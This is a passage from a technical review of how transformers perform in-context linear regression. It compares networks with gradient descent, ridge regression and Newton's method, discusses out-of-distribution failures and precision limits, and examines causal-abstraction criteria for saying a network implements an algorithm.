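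This figure is limited evidence because the two estimators largely agree on training tasks once the context is long. The predicted values of π provide stronger support, since they had a correlation of 0.99 with how close each network was to one estimator or the other. The networks thus seem to pass through intermediate predictions instead of switching abruptly. This does not show that they average the results of two separate calculations, since a single calculation could also produce intermediate values.

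Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler task, predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, and found that they drifted slowly toward the pool estimator even with many urns. They present this as a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, but the urn experiments used pools of at most 4,096 tasks, well below the threshold for the main regression network in the 2023 paper. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, the change can also take arbitrarily long when ΔL is tiny.

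Two papers are consistent with a real threshold in the number of training tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks but falls steadily when there are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Above about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that they would memorize none above about 5,000. The paper hypothesizes a critical number of tasks beyond which a network never memorizes, but an extrapolation on a different task cannot show whether regression has such a threshold.

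### Choosing an algorithm from the context

In the results so far, the pool of training tasks and the training time determined which estimator a network resembled. A single trained network could also apply different algorithms to different contexts. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that transformers can do this in two ways.

The first is a method a statistician might use to choose a ridge penalty. The transformer splits the context into a training part and a validation part. It fits ridge regression to the training part with K different penalties, using separate attention heads for each, and measures each solution's error on the validation part. Three more layers then combine the solutions whose validation error is close to the lowest. The construction uses attention with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, instead of softmax.

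The second is a test of the labels before any fitting. One attention layer with six heads calculates the share of labels that are exactly 0 or 1. If all are, later layers perform logistic regression, a standard classification method. If the labels vary continuously, later layers perform least squares.

Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on mixed tasks in 20 dimensions. A network trained on several noise levels came close to the best possible error at noise standard deviations of both 0.1 and 0.5. No ridge regression with a single fixed penalty could do this. Networks trained on just one of the two levels did well on that level and worse on the other.

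These results show that the network adapts to the noise, but not that it selects one of several ridge regressions. The best predictor for mixed noise levels is a weighted average of ridge solutions, with weights that depend on the context. If only the two tested levels are possible, a rough calculation puts the odds in favour of the right one near even after five examples and typically at 25 to 1 or better after 20. An ideal predictor therefore averages the solutions in short contexts and nearly selects one in long contexts, so measuring the error after 20 examples cannot distinguish it from a predictor that always selects one.

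Short contexts would make a better test. In the two-example context, OLS gives (1, 1) and ridge regression with penalty 1 gives (0.5, 0.8). A network that selects one of these methods would give one of these results, while a network that averages them equally would give (0.75, 0.90). A network that adjusts the ridge penalty so that the first entry is 0.75 would give 0.92 for the second.

Wakayama and Suzuki's comparisons favour interpolation, since their GPT-2 model closely matched a probability-weighted average over two kinds of task. A model can also interpolate without a set of separate algorithms. For example, the small linear networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues adapt to noise through a term that depends on the size of the labels, without first fitting several ridge regressions.

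Task types are easier to tell apart than noise levels, because a continuous label almost never exactly equals a class label. A network that Bai and colleagues trained on both regression and classification came close to the best baseline on each. But it may not need two algorithms to do this, because the classification score depends only on the sign of the prediction, which a suitably regularized linear regression could get right in most cases.

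### Tasks from part of the space

A large pool from the full normal distribution has vectors pointing in all directions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some directions are missing, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They drew task vectors of length 1 from a cap of the sphere, meaning all vectors within some angle of a fixed direction. They trained ten-layer GPT-2-style models on ten-dimensional tasks with 50 examples, and tested them on vectors from the whole sphere.

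Without label noise, models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did equally well everywhere, even on vectors nearly opposite the centre of the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. But the change does not require nearly complete coverage, since it occurred at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. The test vectors were also far from the training data, and a vector at 175° is 55° from the edge of the cap.

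As in the experiments with large pools, the networks did not learn the Bayesian predictor for their training tasks. That predictor averages only vectors from the cap, so it cannot recover a vector from the opposite side. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better than the Bayesian predictor on distant tasks, although they were not yet accurate there.

The narrow caps show that a network can closely match a textbook algorithm on its training tasks but differ from it on others. With 50 noiseless examples in ten dimensions, OLS finds any weight vector exactly. A model trained on half the sphere can predict about as well as OLS in that half and still fail in the other. In short contexts, the specialized models did better than OLS inside the cap because their predictions reflected which vectors were likely.

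Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying both the width of the cap and the number of training vectors. Models trained on few vectors failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many vectors generalized within the cap if it was narrow and to the whole sphere if it was wide. The critical angle was the same in models with two or three layers as in models with ten, so it does not seem to depend on how many steps of an iterative method a network can run.

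Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, restricted the tasks in a different way and obtained an exact theory for one layer of linear attention. Their task vectors have d entries but lie almost entirely in an r-dimensional subspace, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. The trained layer takes one gradient step and projects the result onto this subspace. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ, the projection loses the part of w that sticks out. In long contexts, the squared error approaches

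$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

When each training task instead comes from one of two perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces, the layer projects onto the combined 2r-dimensional space. It can therefore also handle vectors that mix the two, even though such mixtures have essentially zero probability in training. For r = 5 and no noise, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.5 with 100 examples, while always predicting zero gives an error of 5.

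The single layer generalizes this way because its one matrix can store a projection onto the combined space but cannot express the rule that each task lies in one subspace or the other. A deep transformer could in principle learn that rule and choose a subspace from the context, so Kwon and colleagues also trained six-layer GPT-2 models on 20-dimensional tasks. These models generalized to the mixtures too.

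In long contexts, the errors of the GPT-2 models trained on a single subspace matched the formula for the linear layer when the models were tested on tilted subspaces. OLS would have made no error, because the examples had no noise and far outnumbered the dimensions. The models had evidently learned a procedure that discards directions absent from training.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning generalizes to new tasks that lie in the span of the training tasks, the set of all their weighted sums. The cap experiments show that this is not enough for deep networks, because models trained on a narrow cap failed on tasks from elsewhere on the sphere, even though such a cap spans all ten dimensions. A single linear layer can learn only the directions in which the tasks vary and how much they vary in each, whereas a deep transformer can also learn that some combinations of those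 directions never occur.

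## Precision and unfamiliar inputs

A transformer trained on a narrow range of weight vectors can match OLS on that range and fail outside it. Gradient descent works on any regression problem if its step size suits the data, and more steps bring it as close to the OLS solution as numerical precision allows. In 2025, three groups tested whether trained transformers share these two properties, and all found that they do not.

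### What a fixed gradient routine would do

A network with frozen weights can implement only a limited number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes set during training. The fair baseline is therefore gradient descent with the same restrictions, which also fails on some unfamiliar problems.

Rescaling the labels does not cause such failures, because OLS, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, GD++ and Newton's method all make predictions that are linear in the labels. Multiplying the labels by ten only multiplies the squared error by 100.

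Each gradient step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by 1 − ηs. Multiplying all inputs by c changes this factor to 1 − ηc²s. The table shows the effect in the two-example context, with eigenvalues 1 and 4 and the best fixed step size, η = 0.4.

| Change | Error left after four steps, first coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| Labels times 10 | 13% | 13% |
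| Inputs times 0.5 | 66% | 13% |
| Inputs times 2 | 13% | 85,000% |

Newton's method, like gradient descent, can fail when inputs grow if it always starts from the same estimate. The single trained layer of linear attention fails on rescaled inputs exactly as one gradient step does. A transformer that fails on larger inputs may therefore still be running gradient descent. Failure on rescaled labels, however, is evidence that it isn't running any of these algorithms.

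### An error floor near 10⁻⁸

Garg and colleagues' 2022 transformer had a normalized squared error of 0.02 when given 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, a problem on which OLS makes no error. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tested how low the error can get on easier problems, with 20 examples in five dimensions.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers. At first the error fell faster per added layer than it does per step of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. But networks with 32 and 64 layers were about equally accurate, and the best squared error was around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, a squared error about a million times lower.

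The number of steps does not explain this gap. For standard normal inputs, random-matrix theory predicts a condition number of about 9, so gradient descent needs about 70 steps to reach an error of 10⁻¹⁴. If every layer took one accurate step, going from 32 to 64 layers would cut the error more than a millionfold.

However, inaccurate gradient steps could explain the error floor. At this condition number, each step shrinks the remaining error in the slowest direction to 80% of its previous size. If each step also adds a new error of size e, the total levels off at up to 5e, regardless of the number of steps. A squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, so steps each off by about 0.00002 would produce the same floor. The floor therefore rules out precise gradient descent but is consistent with an approximate version.

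### Approximate multiplication

A gradient step multiplies numbers from the context together, such as an example's error and its input. Liu and colleagues trained transformers separately on three operations that gradient descent and Newton's method require. Two layers were enough to reach a squared error of 10⁻⁸ when copying tokens or applying a fixed matrix. Even eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying two halves of a token entry by entry.

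Liu and colleagues also proved that one layer of softmax attention with a single head cannot compute u² exactly for every input u. The layer outputs an average of values that are linear in the tokens, so its output can grow at most in proportion to the largest token, while u² grows faster than u.

The theorem still allows a good approximation on a limited range. Suppose one token holds u and another has the value zero. Two heads with opposite signs, like those in the trained layers of He and colleagues, can compute

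$$\frac{2}{\omega}\,u\tanh\left(\frac{\omega u}{2}\right)\approx u^2.$$

With ω = 0.1, this gives 0.999 for u = 1 and 92 for u = 10, but 2,000 instead of 10,000 for u = 100. A smaller ω extends the accurate range, but it also increases the factor 2/ω, which magnifies small errors in the weights.

### Training on the gradient itself

The error floor has causes besides softmax. Liu and colleagues also studied BaseConv, a network that replaces attention with convolutions and direct multiplication of token entries. With hand-set weights, it performed gradient descent down to an error of about 10⁻¹³, even at 100 layers. But when they trained it on regression in the usual way, it did no better than transformers, and the largest versions were 100 times worse than transformers of the same size.

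Next, the researchers made the task easier by using the gradient itself as the training target. Choosing training problems at random at each step still limited precision, because the resulting noise eventually drowned out the remaining signal. To reduce this noise, they adjusted the learning rate according to how well the updates from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates. With these changes, a three-layer BaseConv network and a three-layer linear-attention network both learned the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. When the researchers used the networks' outputs in place of the true gradient in ordinary gradient descent, the final error was about 10⁻¹².

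The error rose from 5 × 10⁻¹³ when the model learned one step to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when it learned four at once, and training became unstable beyond four steps. Adding layer normalization made deeper networks trainable but increased the error at least a thousandfold.

These networks were trained to compute gradient steps, so they are mainly useful for checking out-of-distribution tests themselves. When Liu and colleagues increased the spread of the hidden weight vectors, the BaseConv loop stayed accurate, but the linear-attention loop diverged once the spread exceeded four times the training value. The linear-attention network had matched the gradient almost to rounding error on its training range. A network can therefore fail this test even if it computes gradient steps very precisely on familiar problems.

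### Rescaled labels

Liu and colleagues gave the same test to a 12-layer transformer trained on ordinary regression. They kept the input distribution unchanged but made the hidden weight vectors, and therefore the labels, ten times as large. The squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸. With any method whose predictions are linear in the labels, it would have grown by a factor of 100, however few steps the method took.

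Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found the same failure on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, which they have since revised. They trained 12-layer transformers on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients between −σ and σ. For straight lines, the squared error was 0.000009 at σ = 1, 0.04 at σ = 2 and 27 at σ = 10, where always predicting zero would give 44. An algorithm linear in the labels with the same error at σ = 1 would have reached only 0.0009 at σ = 10.

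Naim and colleagues describe the transformer's failure as a cliff, in contrast to the smooth decline of kernel methods. The kernel methods' errors grew by a factor of roughly 100, as they must because their predictions are linear in the labels. The transformer's failure looks like a cliff because its error within the training range is so small, and how steep it looks depends on the scale of the plot. Relative to the size of the labels, its squared error rose from 2% at σ = 2 to 15% at σ = 3 and 65% at σ = 10.

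In a more direct test, all labels in a prompt were multiplied by a common factor, and the transformers' predictions grew more slowly than the labels. This is good evidence that these transformers do not run any of the candidate algorithms exactly across all label sizes.

### Rescaled inputs and unseen directions

Hill and colleagues mostly changed the inputs instead. In their main experiment, all training inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space. They then tested the transformer on inputs from the ten directions perpendicular to that subspace and from the full space. In other experiments, they restricted the weight vectors in the same way, or trained on the full space and rescaled the inputs. The last column of the table gives the behaviour the algebra predicts for gradient descent with fixed settings.

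| Test | OLS error | Transformer error | Fixed gradient routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, enough examples | near zero | orders of magnitude higher | some error remains |
| Inputs from unseen directions | near zero | far higher than in training | plain steps work as before |
| Inputs from all directions | near zero | far higher than in training | plain steps slowly diverge |
| Weight vectors from unseen directions | near zero | far higher than in training | plain steps work as before |
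| Inputs times 0.5 to 10 | flat | grows rapidly away from 1 | diverges for larger inputs |

The test with rescaled inputs provides little evidence about whether transformers learn gradient descent. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of S typically lie between 3.4 and 117, which makes the best fixed step size about 0.017. If the inputs grow by 25% and the step size stays the same, each step roughly doubles the error along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and 12 steps multiply it by about 5,000. Training on inputs scaled by 1, 2 and 3 made the transformer much more robust.

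The full-space test has a similar problem. A step size tuned for 10 dimensions is slightly too large for 20, and 12 steps of that size would multiply the largest error about thirtyfold.

Unseen directions are a fair test of plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, but this training gives a network no incentive to do so. After a warm-up phase, the training inputs lie entirely in a ten-dimensional subspace, so the loss hardly depends on how the network's first matrix maps directions outside it. A network could therefore run perfect gradient descent on this matrix's output and still fail on unseen directions. A learned preconditioner is just as unreliable in those directions. With restricted weight vectors, discarding the unused directions can even improve the training loss. The transformer trained this way did something similar, since its induced weight vector was about nine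 times as long inside the training subspace as outside it.

Hill and colleagues tested whether their transformer runs OLS on the familiar part of each input. They projected mixed inputs onto the training subspace, applied OLS, and found that its errors differed from the transformer's. This rules out a clean projection followed by OLS, but the transformer could still be running a regression algorithm that the unfamiliar part disturbs because the first matrix lets it through.

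Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, and it failed on inputs between −1 and 0, even though these were no larger in magnitude. The failure is evidence against plain gradient descent, which by symmetry would do equally well on both intervals, but not against preconditioned gradient descent. If the preconditioner is the inverse of the average data matrix for the first interval, then in a long context gradient descent solves the problem in one step on that interval, but on the second interval each step multiplies part of the error by about 13.

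### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also examined the hidden states just before the final read-out. For each prompt, they put these vectors in a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions in which the hidden states are largest. For familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same for every prompt. For unfamiliar prompts, the hidden states spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

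To build a detector from this spectral signature, they measured how well each prompt's two leading directions matched a reference set, then fitted a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts.

| Transformer trained on | Prompts from the ten directions inside the region | Prompts from the other ten inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Ten directions | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 directions | 91% | 93% |

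The second row shows that the signature depends on what the network was trained on, not on the chosen subspace. Loss was also higher where the match was weaker.

The two directions account for nearly all of the prediction. Removing everything else from the final hidden states changed the restricted network's predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195, about 2% of the variance of its labels. This reveals little about the algorithm, because the final state only has to encode one number. If that state has already been normalized to a fixed length, it needs at least two directions, since a vector of fixed length can vary only by changing direction. The signature is a useful warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, but any accurate algorithm could produce it.

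### Output limits and concentrated attention

Naim and colleagues propose two architectural causes for the failures. The first is the layer normalization before the read-out. It limits the length of the vector that the read-out receives, so the prediction cannot exceed some fixed size. A straight line has no such limit, so a network of this kind must fail to match it when the inputs are large enough. The predictions did settle at fixed values as the query moved far outside the training range.

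The authors acknowledge that this limit does not explain where the predictions settle. In one variant of the network, trained on straight lines, the predictions settled at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. The labels in training ranged from −2 to 2, so the network could produce larger outputs.

The second proposed cause is attention that concentrates on too few tokens. If the largest attention score exceeds all others by at least Δ, every other token receives at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the largest weight. The gap between the two largest scores grew as the query moved outside the training range. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of tokens as $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights. In the first layer, this number fell to about 1.8 when queries ranged up to nine times the training limit. However, some sharp attention is normal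 in this layer because token binding requires it.

They then changed the suspected parts and trained new networks. The table gives squared errors for straight lines.

| Network | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| No final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36 |
| Final normalization scale fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 39 |
| Flatter softmax | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30 |
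| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 30 |
| No attention or normalization | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 42 |
| Standard, trained on inputs and coefficients up to ±10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Ridge regression built in | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

Removing either suspected cause did not fix the failure, and neither did changing an already trained transformer. Removing the trained transformer's final normalization raised its error to 434 even at σ = 1, though its read-out had never received unnormalized vectors. Flattening its attention also increased the error at σ = 10.

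Naim and colleagues measured the concentration of attention with unusual queries, but tested the remedies with ordinary queries and larger coefficients. The remedies might still help with unusual queries.

The most informative case is the network without attention or normalization, the two proposed causes. It applies one MLP to each example, averages the results, and feeds the average and the query into a second MLP. It still fails at least as badly on large coefficients. A simpler explanation for all these networks is that training rewarded accuracy only for labels of a certain size. The transformer trained on a wider range fits this explanation, since its error stayed below 0.5 throughout, although its error at σ = 1 was much larger. Widening the range to ±100 gave errors above 2,000 even on problems within the training range.

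In the last network, the transformer sees only the inputs and produces features, and a built-in ridge regression fits the labels. This makes the prediction linear in the labels, so the error grows by about the expected factor of 100. Dividing the labels by their typical size and rescaling the prediction afterwards has the same effect. Naim and colleagues found that this reduced the error at large σ but raised it to 0.10 at σ = 1.

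### An algorithm that works only on its training range

These results leave open the possibility that the network carries out approximate steps that are accurate only for numbers of the size seen in training, a third option besides exact gradient descent and no regression algorithm at all. The squaring formula above shows how this can happen in softmax attention, and it also happened in the linear-attention network trained on gradients, which has no softmax.

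Out-of-distribution failures are poor evidence of whether a transformer has learned an approximate algorithm or a flexible interpolation, because both break down outside the training range. Applying the same changes within that range would be more informative. For example, halving all labels keeps them at a familiar size, and a network that approximates one of the candidate algorithms should then halve its predictions.

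Another way to compare algorithms is to look for small changes to a prompt that cause large errors. Zhang and Cao cite work from 2024 in which these adversarial changes transferred poorly between transformers and classical regression algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random starting weights. Some of the weaknesses are therefore specific to one network and cannot show that transformers in general run a different algorithm.

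Training can also make a learned procedure more general. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a single layer of linear attention that refines its estimate of the weight vector over several iterations before answering. With more iterations during training, the layer moved closer to a general gradient-descent solver and did better on unfamiliar problems, even when its loss on the training distribution was already zero. Several procedures fit the training distribution equally well, and the number of iterations influenced which one the layer learned. The layer's simplified weights made a gradient-descent solution easy to reach, so the result may not carry over to full transformers.

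## What each kind of match can show

When several procedures fit the same training data, a match between a network and an algorithm can mean very different things. The experiments test four levels of agreement:

- Familiar outputs: the network and the algorithm make the same predictions on contexts and queries like those in training.
- All outputs: they make the same predictions on every context and query, however unusual.
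- Steps: the network also computes the algorithm's intermediate quantities, in the algorithm's order.
- Mechanism: the weights carry out the algorithm's operations, and changing an intermediate quantity inside the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm without following the same steps, and it can follow the same steps through a different mechanism. It can also follow the steps on familiar inputs but fail to on others, so a claim about steps or mechanism should specify which inputs it covers.

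### Ten cases compared

The table places ten experiments on this scale. "In part" means researchers found some of the expected intermediate quantities but did not show that the network uses them or that no other algorithm would produce them.

| Study | Model | Data | Method | Best match | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues | one layer, linear attention | noiseless regression | comparing and averaging weights | one gradient step | mechanism |
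| Lutz and colleagues | four layers, linear attention | low-rank matrices with a missing block | pruning weights to a rule, comparing activations | GD++, also named EAGLE | mechanism, on familiar data |
| Akyürek and colleagues, predictions | 16 layers, softmax | regression with and without noise | comparing predictions and induced weights | ridge regression or OLS | familiar outputs |
| Akyürek and colleagues, probes | softmax transformer | four-dimensional regression | probes | no single algorithm | steps, in part |
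| Fu and colleagues | 12 layers, softmax | noiseless regression | a read-out for each layer | Newton or a similarly fast method | steps, in part |
| von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues | up to seven layers, softmax | sequences from dynamical systems | loss curves and probes | iterative least squares | steps, in part |
| He and colleagues | one layer, softmax, two heads | noisy regression | reading weights | one centred gradient step | mechanism, for small attention scores |
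| Huang, Wang and Lee | one layer, linear attention, written-out steps | regression with a gradient-descent teacher | reading weights | gradient descent | mechanism |
| Raventós and colleagues | eight layers, softmax | a fixed pool of tasks | comparing predictions | pool estimator or ridge regression | familiar outputs |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 layers, softmax | regression, tested on larger labels | growth of the error | none | all outputs ruled out |

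All the networks at the mechanism level have one layer or use only linear attention. In linear attention, two weight products determine everything a head computes, so researchers can read the algorithm from them. Weights are rarely this easy to interpret. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small fully connected network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Inspecting its weights does not show whether it compares the objects within each pair before comparing the results.

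Lutz and colleagues also found the same update rule when each attention head saw only part of the data, and again when attention worked with only five dimensions. In both cases, the rule reproduced the activations with a mean squared difference per entry below 0.00015. The network of Huang, Wang and Lee is weaker evidence about what training favours, because gradient descent supplied its training targets.

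In July 2026, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* called the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". That is fair for full transformers but understates the evidence for a single layer of linear attention.

### Why outputs do not determine the steps

On familiar data, training rewards any network that gets close to the Bayes-optimal answer, whatever steps it takes.

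Even agreement on all possible inputs would not identify the steps. Many of the candidate methods produce a weight vector of the form

$$w=q(S)\,X^\top y,$$

where q is a polynomial. For two gradient steps of size η from zero, q(s) = 2η − η²s. One Newton step from ηI gives exactly the same polynomial. Two layers of GD++ with step sizes η₁ and η₂ give

$$q(s)=\eta_1+\eta_2(1-\gamma s)^2(1-\eta_1 s).$$

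(With a fixed preconditioner P, the polynomial is in PS and acts on $PX^\top y$.)

Any such method makes the same predictions as plain gradient descent with suitable step sizes, if the polynomial's coefficients are the same for every context. The remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is 1 − s·q(s). This equals 1 at s = 0, so it is a product of factors of the form 1 − ηs, each of which corresponds to one gradient step.

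Take two layers of GD++ with γ = 0.1 and step sizes 0.2 and 0.89, as in the earlier example. They make the same predictions as four plain gradient steps of sizes 0.20, 0.63, 0.18 and 0.08. For the context x = (1, 0), y = 1 and x = (0, 2), y = 2, both methods give w = (0.78, 1.06), and they agree on every other context too. (For other settings, some step sizes are complex numbers. These come in pairs, and each pair combines into one real update.)

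The methods still differ in how many steps they need, so the layer-by-layer comparison by Fu and colleagues can rule out one plain step of gradient descent per layer, which a comparison of final predictions could not.

Outputs are more useful for ruling algorithms out than for confirming them. For example, a network whose predictions do not scale with the labels cannot be running any of these methods exactly.

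### Comparisons with free parameters

A comparison proves less when researchers can adjust the algorithm to fit the network. Suppose a network runs ridge regression with penalty ½ and, in the same two-example context, produces the weight vector (0.67, 0.89). A researcher who suspects gradient descent with η = 0.2 tries different numbers of steps and finds that six steps give (0.74, 1.00). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is above 0.9999, even though the network takes no gradient steps. The gradient-descent vector is 12% longer, but cosine similarity does not depend on length.

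A similarity this high is too easy to reach in two dimensions, because one adjustable number can nearly fix a direction. It would be more impressive in 20 dimensions. But ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent shrink the same directions, so they resemble each other somewhat in any number of dimensions. The GD++ comparisons used up to two tuned numbers per layer, and Fu and colleagues chose the best number of steps separately for each layer.

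One safeguard is to tune the algorithm on one kind of data and test it on another without further adjustment. For example, researchers could choose the number of steps on contexts of 40 examples, then compare the algorithm's predictions with the transformer's on contexts of 20. They should allow rival algorithms the same amount of tuning.

Fu and colleagues retrained the read-out for each layer, which gives the comparison further freedom. Later layers of many deep networks contain more useful features, so a retrained read-out can become more accurate with depth even if the network does not refine an estimate. A single read-out for all layers would be a stricter test, because it would work only if every layer kept its estimate in the same form.

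Another safeguard is to try the method on a system whose algorithm is known. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for transformers that predict the motion of a frictionless spring. They searched the hidden states for an intermediate quantity from each of three numerical methods. Their best probes explained 66%, 67% and 84% of the variance in these quantities, which might suggest that the networks use all three methods.

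They then constructed artificial hidden states from the quantity with the highest score, the matrix exponential, which maps one state of the spring exactly to the next. Probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these states as on the real ones, so the signs of those methods could be by-products of the matrix exponential. They also replaced real hidden states with reconstructions from each quantity. With the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, versus 11 of 25 with each of the others.

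The regression probes need a similar control, because $X^\top y$ and w are so closely related.

### What "implements gradient descent" should mean

Part of the disagreement about these experiments is over the word "implements". Akyürek and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and steps it uses. They assign their comparisons of predictions to the computational level and their probes to the algorithmic level.

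The distinction between the computational and algorithmic levels is useful, but "What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?" partly blurs it. The paper describes the computational level as identifying "the kind of algorithms" that the network implements, and it calls the changes with depth algorithmic phase transitions. The evidence for those transitions comes from the network's predictions, so it shows only that the function the network computes changed.

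Fu and colleagues limit their claim to "some second-order method" and count the fast convergence of GD++ as support for it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues treat GD++ as a variant of gradient descent, while Lutz and colleagues reject that name and compare the same update to the Newton–Schulz method.

All three groups accept the same equations, so no experiment on the network could settle this disagreement. What to call the method depends on whether one classifies it by its label updates, which are gradient steps, or by its convergence rate, which matches that of a second-order method.

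It makes sense to be strict about what counts as gradient descent, because a similarity of 0.97 still leaves some difference, and a variant that researchers introduce after the standard algorithm fails to fit deserves extra scrutiny.

Calling a layer "gradient descent" can also be uninformative. Linear attention multiplies the query vector by $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, a sum of products of values and keys. A gradient step on a linear model changes its weights by a similar sum, with prediction errors in place of the values and inputs in place of the keys. We can therefore describe any linear attention layer, even one with random weights, as a gradient step by calling its values "errors" and its keys "inputs". The description is informative only if the values contain the errors on the context and the keys contain its inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues established this for their single trained layer.

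Those who accept the description can reply that ordinary software does not meet a stricter standard either. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that "stochastic gradient descent" names a method that programmers can implement in many ways. The Adam optimizer specifies more details, and a particular program specifies still more, such as the learning rate. We can reasonably call a program gradient descent even if it rounds its numbers, diverges on large inputs or stores errors instead of weights, so it would be inconsistent to demand an explicit w or perfect precision from a transformer but not from other programs.

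The description predicts behavior it was not fitted to, which is the strongest part of this reply. The single trained layer failed in the same way as gradient descent when researchers rescaled the inputs, and again when they applied the layer repeatedly. Describing the layer only as a good regressor would not have predicted either failure.

### A causal test

Geiger and colleagues propose a definition of implementation that does not depend on resemblance. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable is computed from others and an experimenter can overwrite any variable. The network N implements the algorithm A if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm:

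$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i))=\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons, so the definition also allows researchers to re-express the hidden state first, for example by rotating it.

Researchers often use two inputs, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the base and the source. They run the network on the base, but replace one intermediate quantity with its value from the source. Then they check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would after the same replacement. Unlike a probe, this test detects only quantities that affect behaviour, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

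This test could distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method in the network of Fu and colleagues, even when the two give identical predictions. For example, the base could be the usual two-example context, and the source could be the same context with the coordinates swapped, which gives inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 2 and 1. On the base, four gradient steps with η = 0.2 and two Newton steps starting from 0.2I both give w = (0.59, 1.00).

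Suppose a researcher intervenes halfway through each algorithm, replacing the running weight vector w in gradient descent and the running estimate M of the inverse of S in Newton's method. Each algorithm then continues on the base input.

| Intervention | Final weight vector | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, either algorithm | (0.59, 1.00) | 1.59 |
| Gradient descent, w from the source | (0.97, 0.97) | 1.95 |
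| Newton, M from the source | (0.42, 0.81) | 1.23 |

The algorithms also differ in which changes to intermediate values affect the output. Overwriting a copy of w halfway through would have no effect on a network that runs Newton's method, because the method needs w only at the end.

Fu and colleagues did not perform such swaps, so by this definition their evidence does not establish that the network implements either algorithm. The swap would also be difficult because their Newton construction stores only the products of M with the example inputs, not M itself. A researcher would have to compute new products for the base inputs instead of copying activations from the source.

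Replacing the keys and values adds little as a test of a single layer of linear attention. The keys carry the inputs and the values carry the labels, so replacing them is equivalent to changing the prompt, and the products of the layer's weight matrices already determine the result.

### How flexible can the translation be?

The definition has a weakness if researchers may choose any translation between network and algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation maps one to the other. One condition is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. In the paper's experiments, flexible translations passed the swap test with 100% accuracy on a language task, even though the models had random weights and could not do the task.

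The same risk applies to regression, though their experiments did not involve it. If a hidden state still contains the whole context, a powerful enough translation can compute w or M from it, much as a strong probe can do the regression itself.

Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids this problem but may miss quantities the network uses, since Akyürek and colleagues had more success with nonlinear probes than with linear ones. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simple translations and accurate ones, but they found that the translation needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. A useful control would therefore apply equally flexible translations to a trained and an untrained network and compare how well each network passes the test.

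Geiger and colleagues accept that every network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that an explanation must also help predict what the system will do in new situations, and that an artificial translation is unlikely to do so. They also accept that a simple algorithm can be a better explanation than a complicated one that fits more exactly, so their view permits saying that a network approximately runs gradient descent.

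By this standard, gradient descent explains the single linear layer well, since it predicts how the layer behaves on rescaled inputs. It explains the 12-layer transformer of Liu and colleagues much less well. That model's error on larger labels grew far faster than gradient descent with any fixed step sizes predicts.
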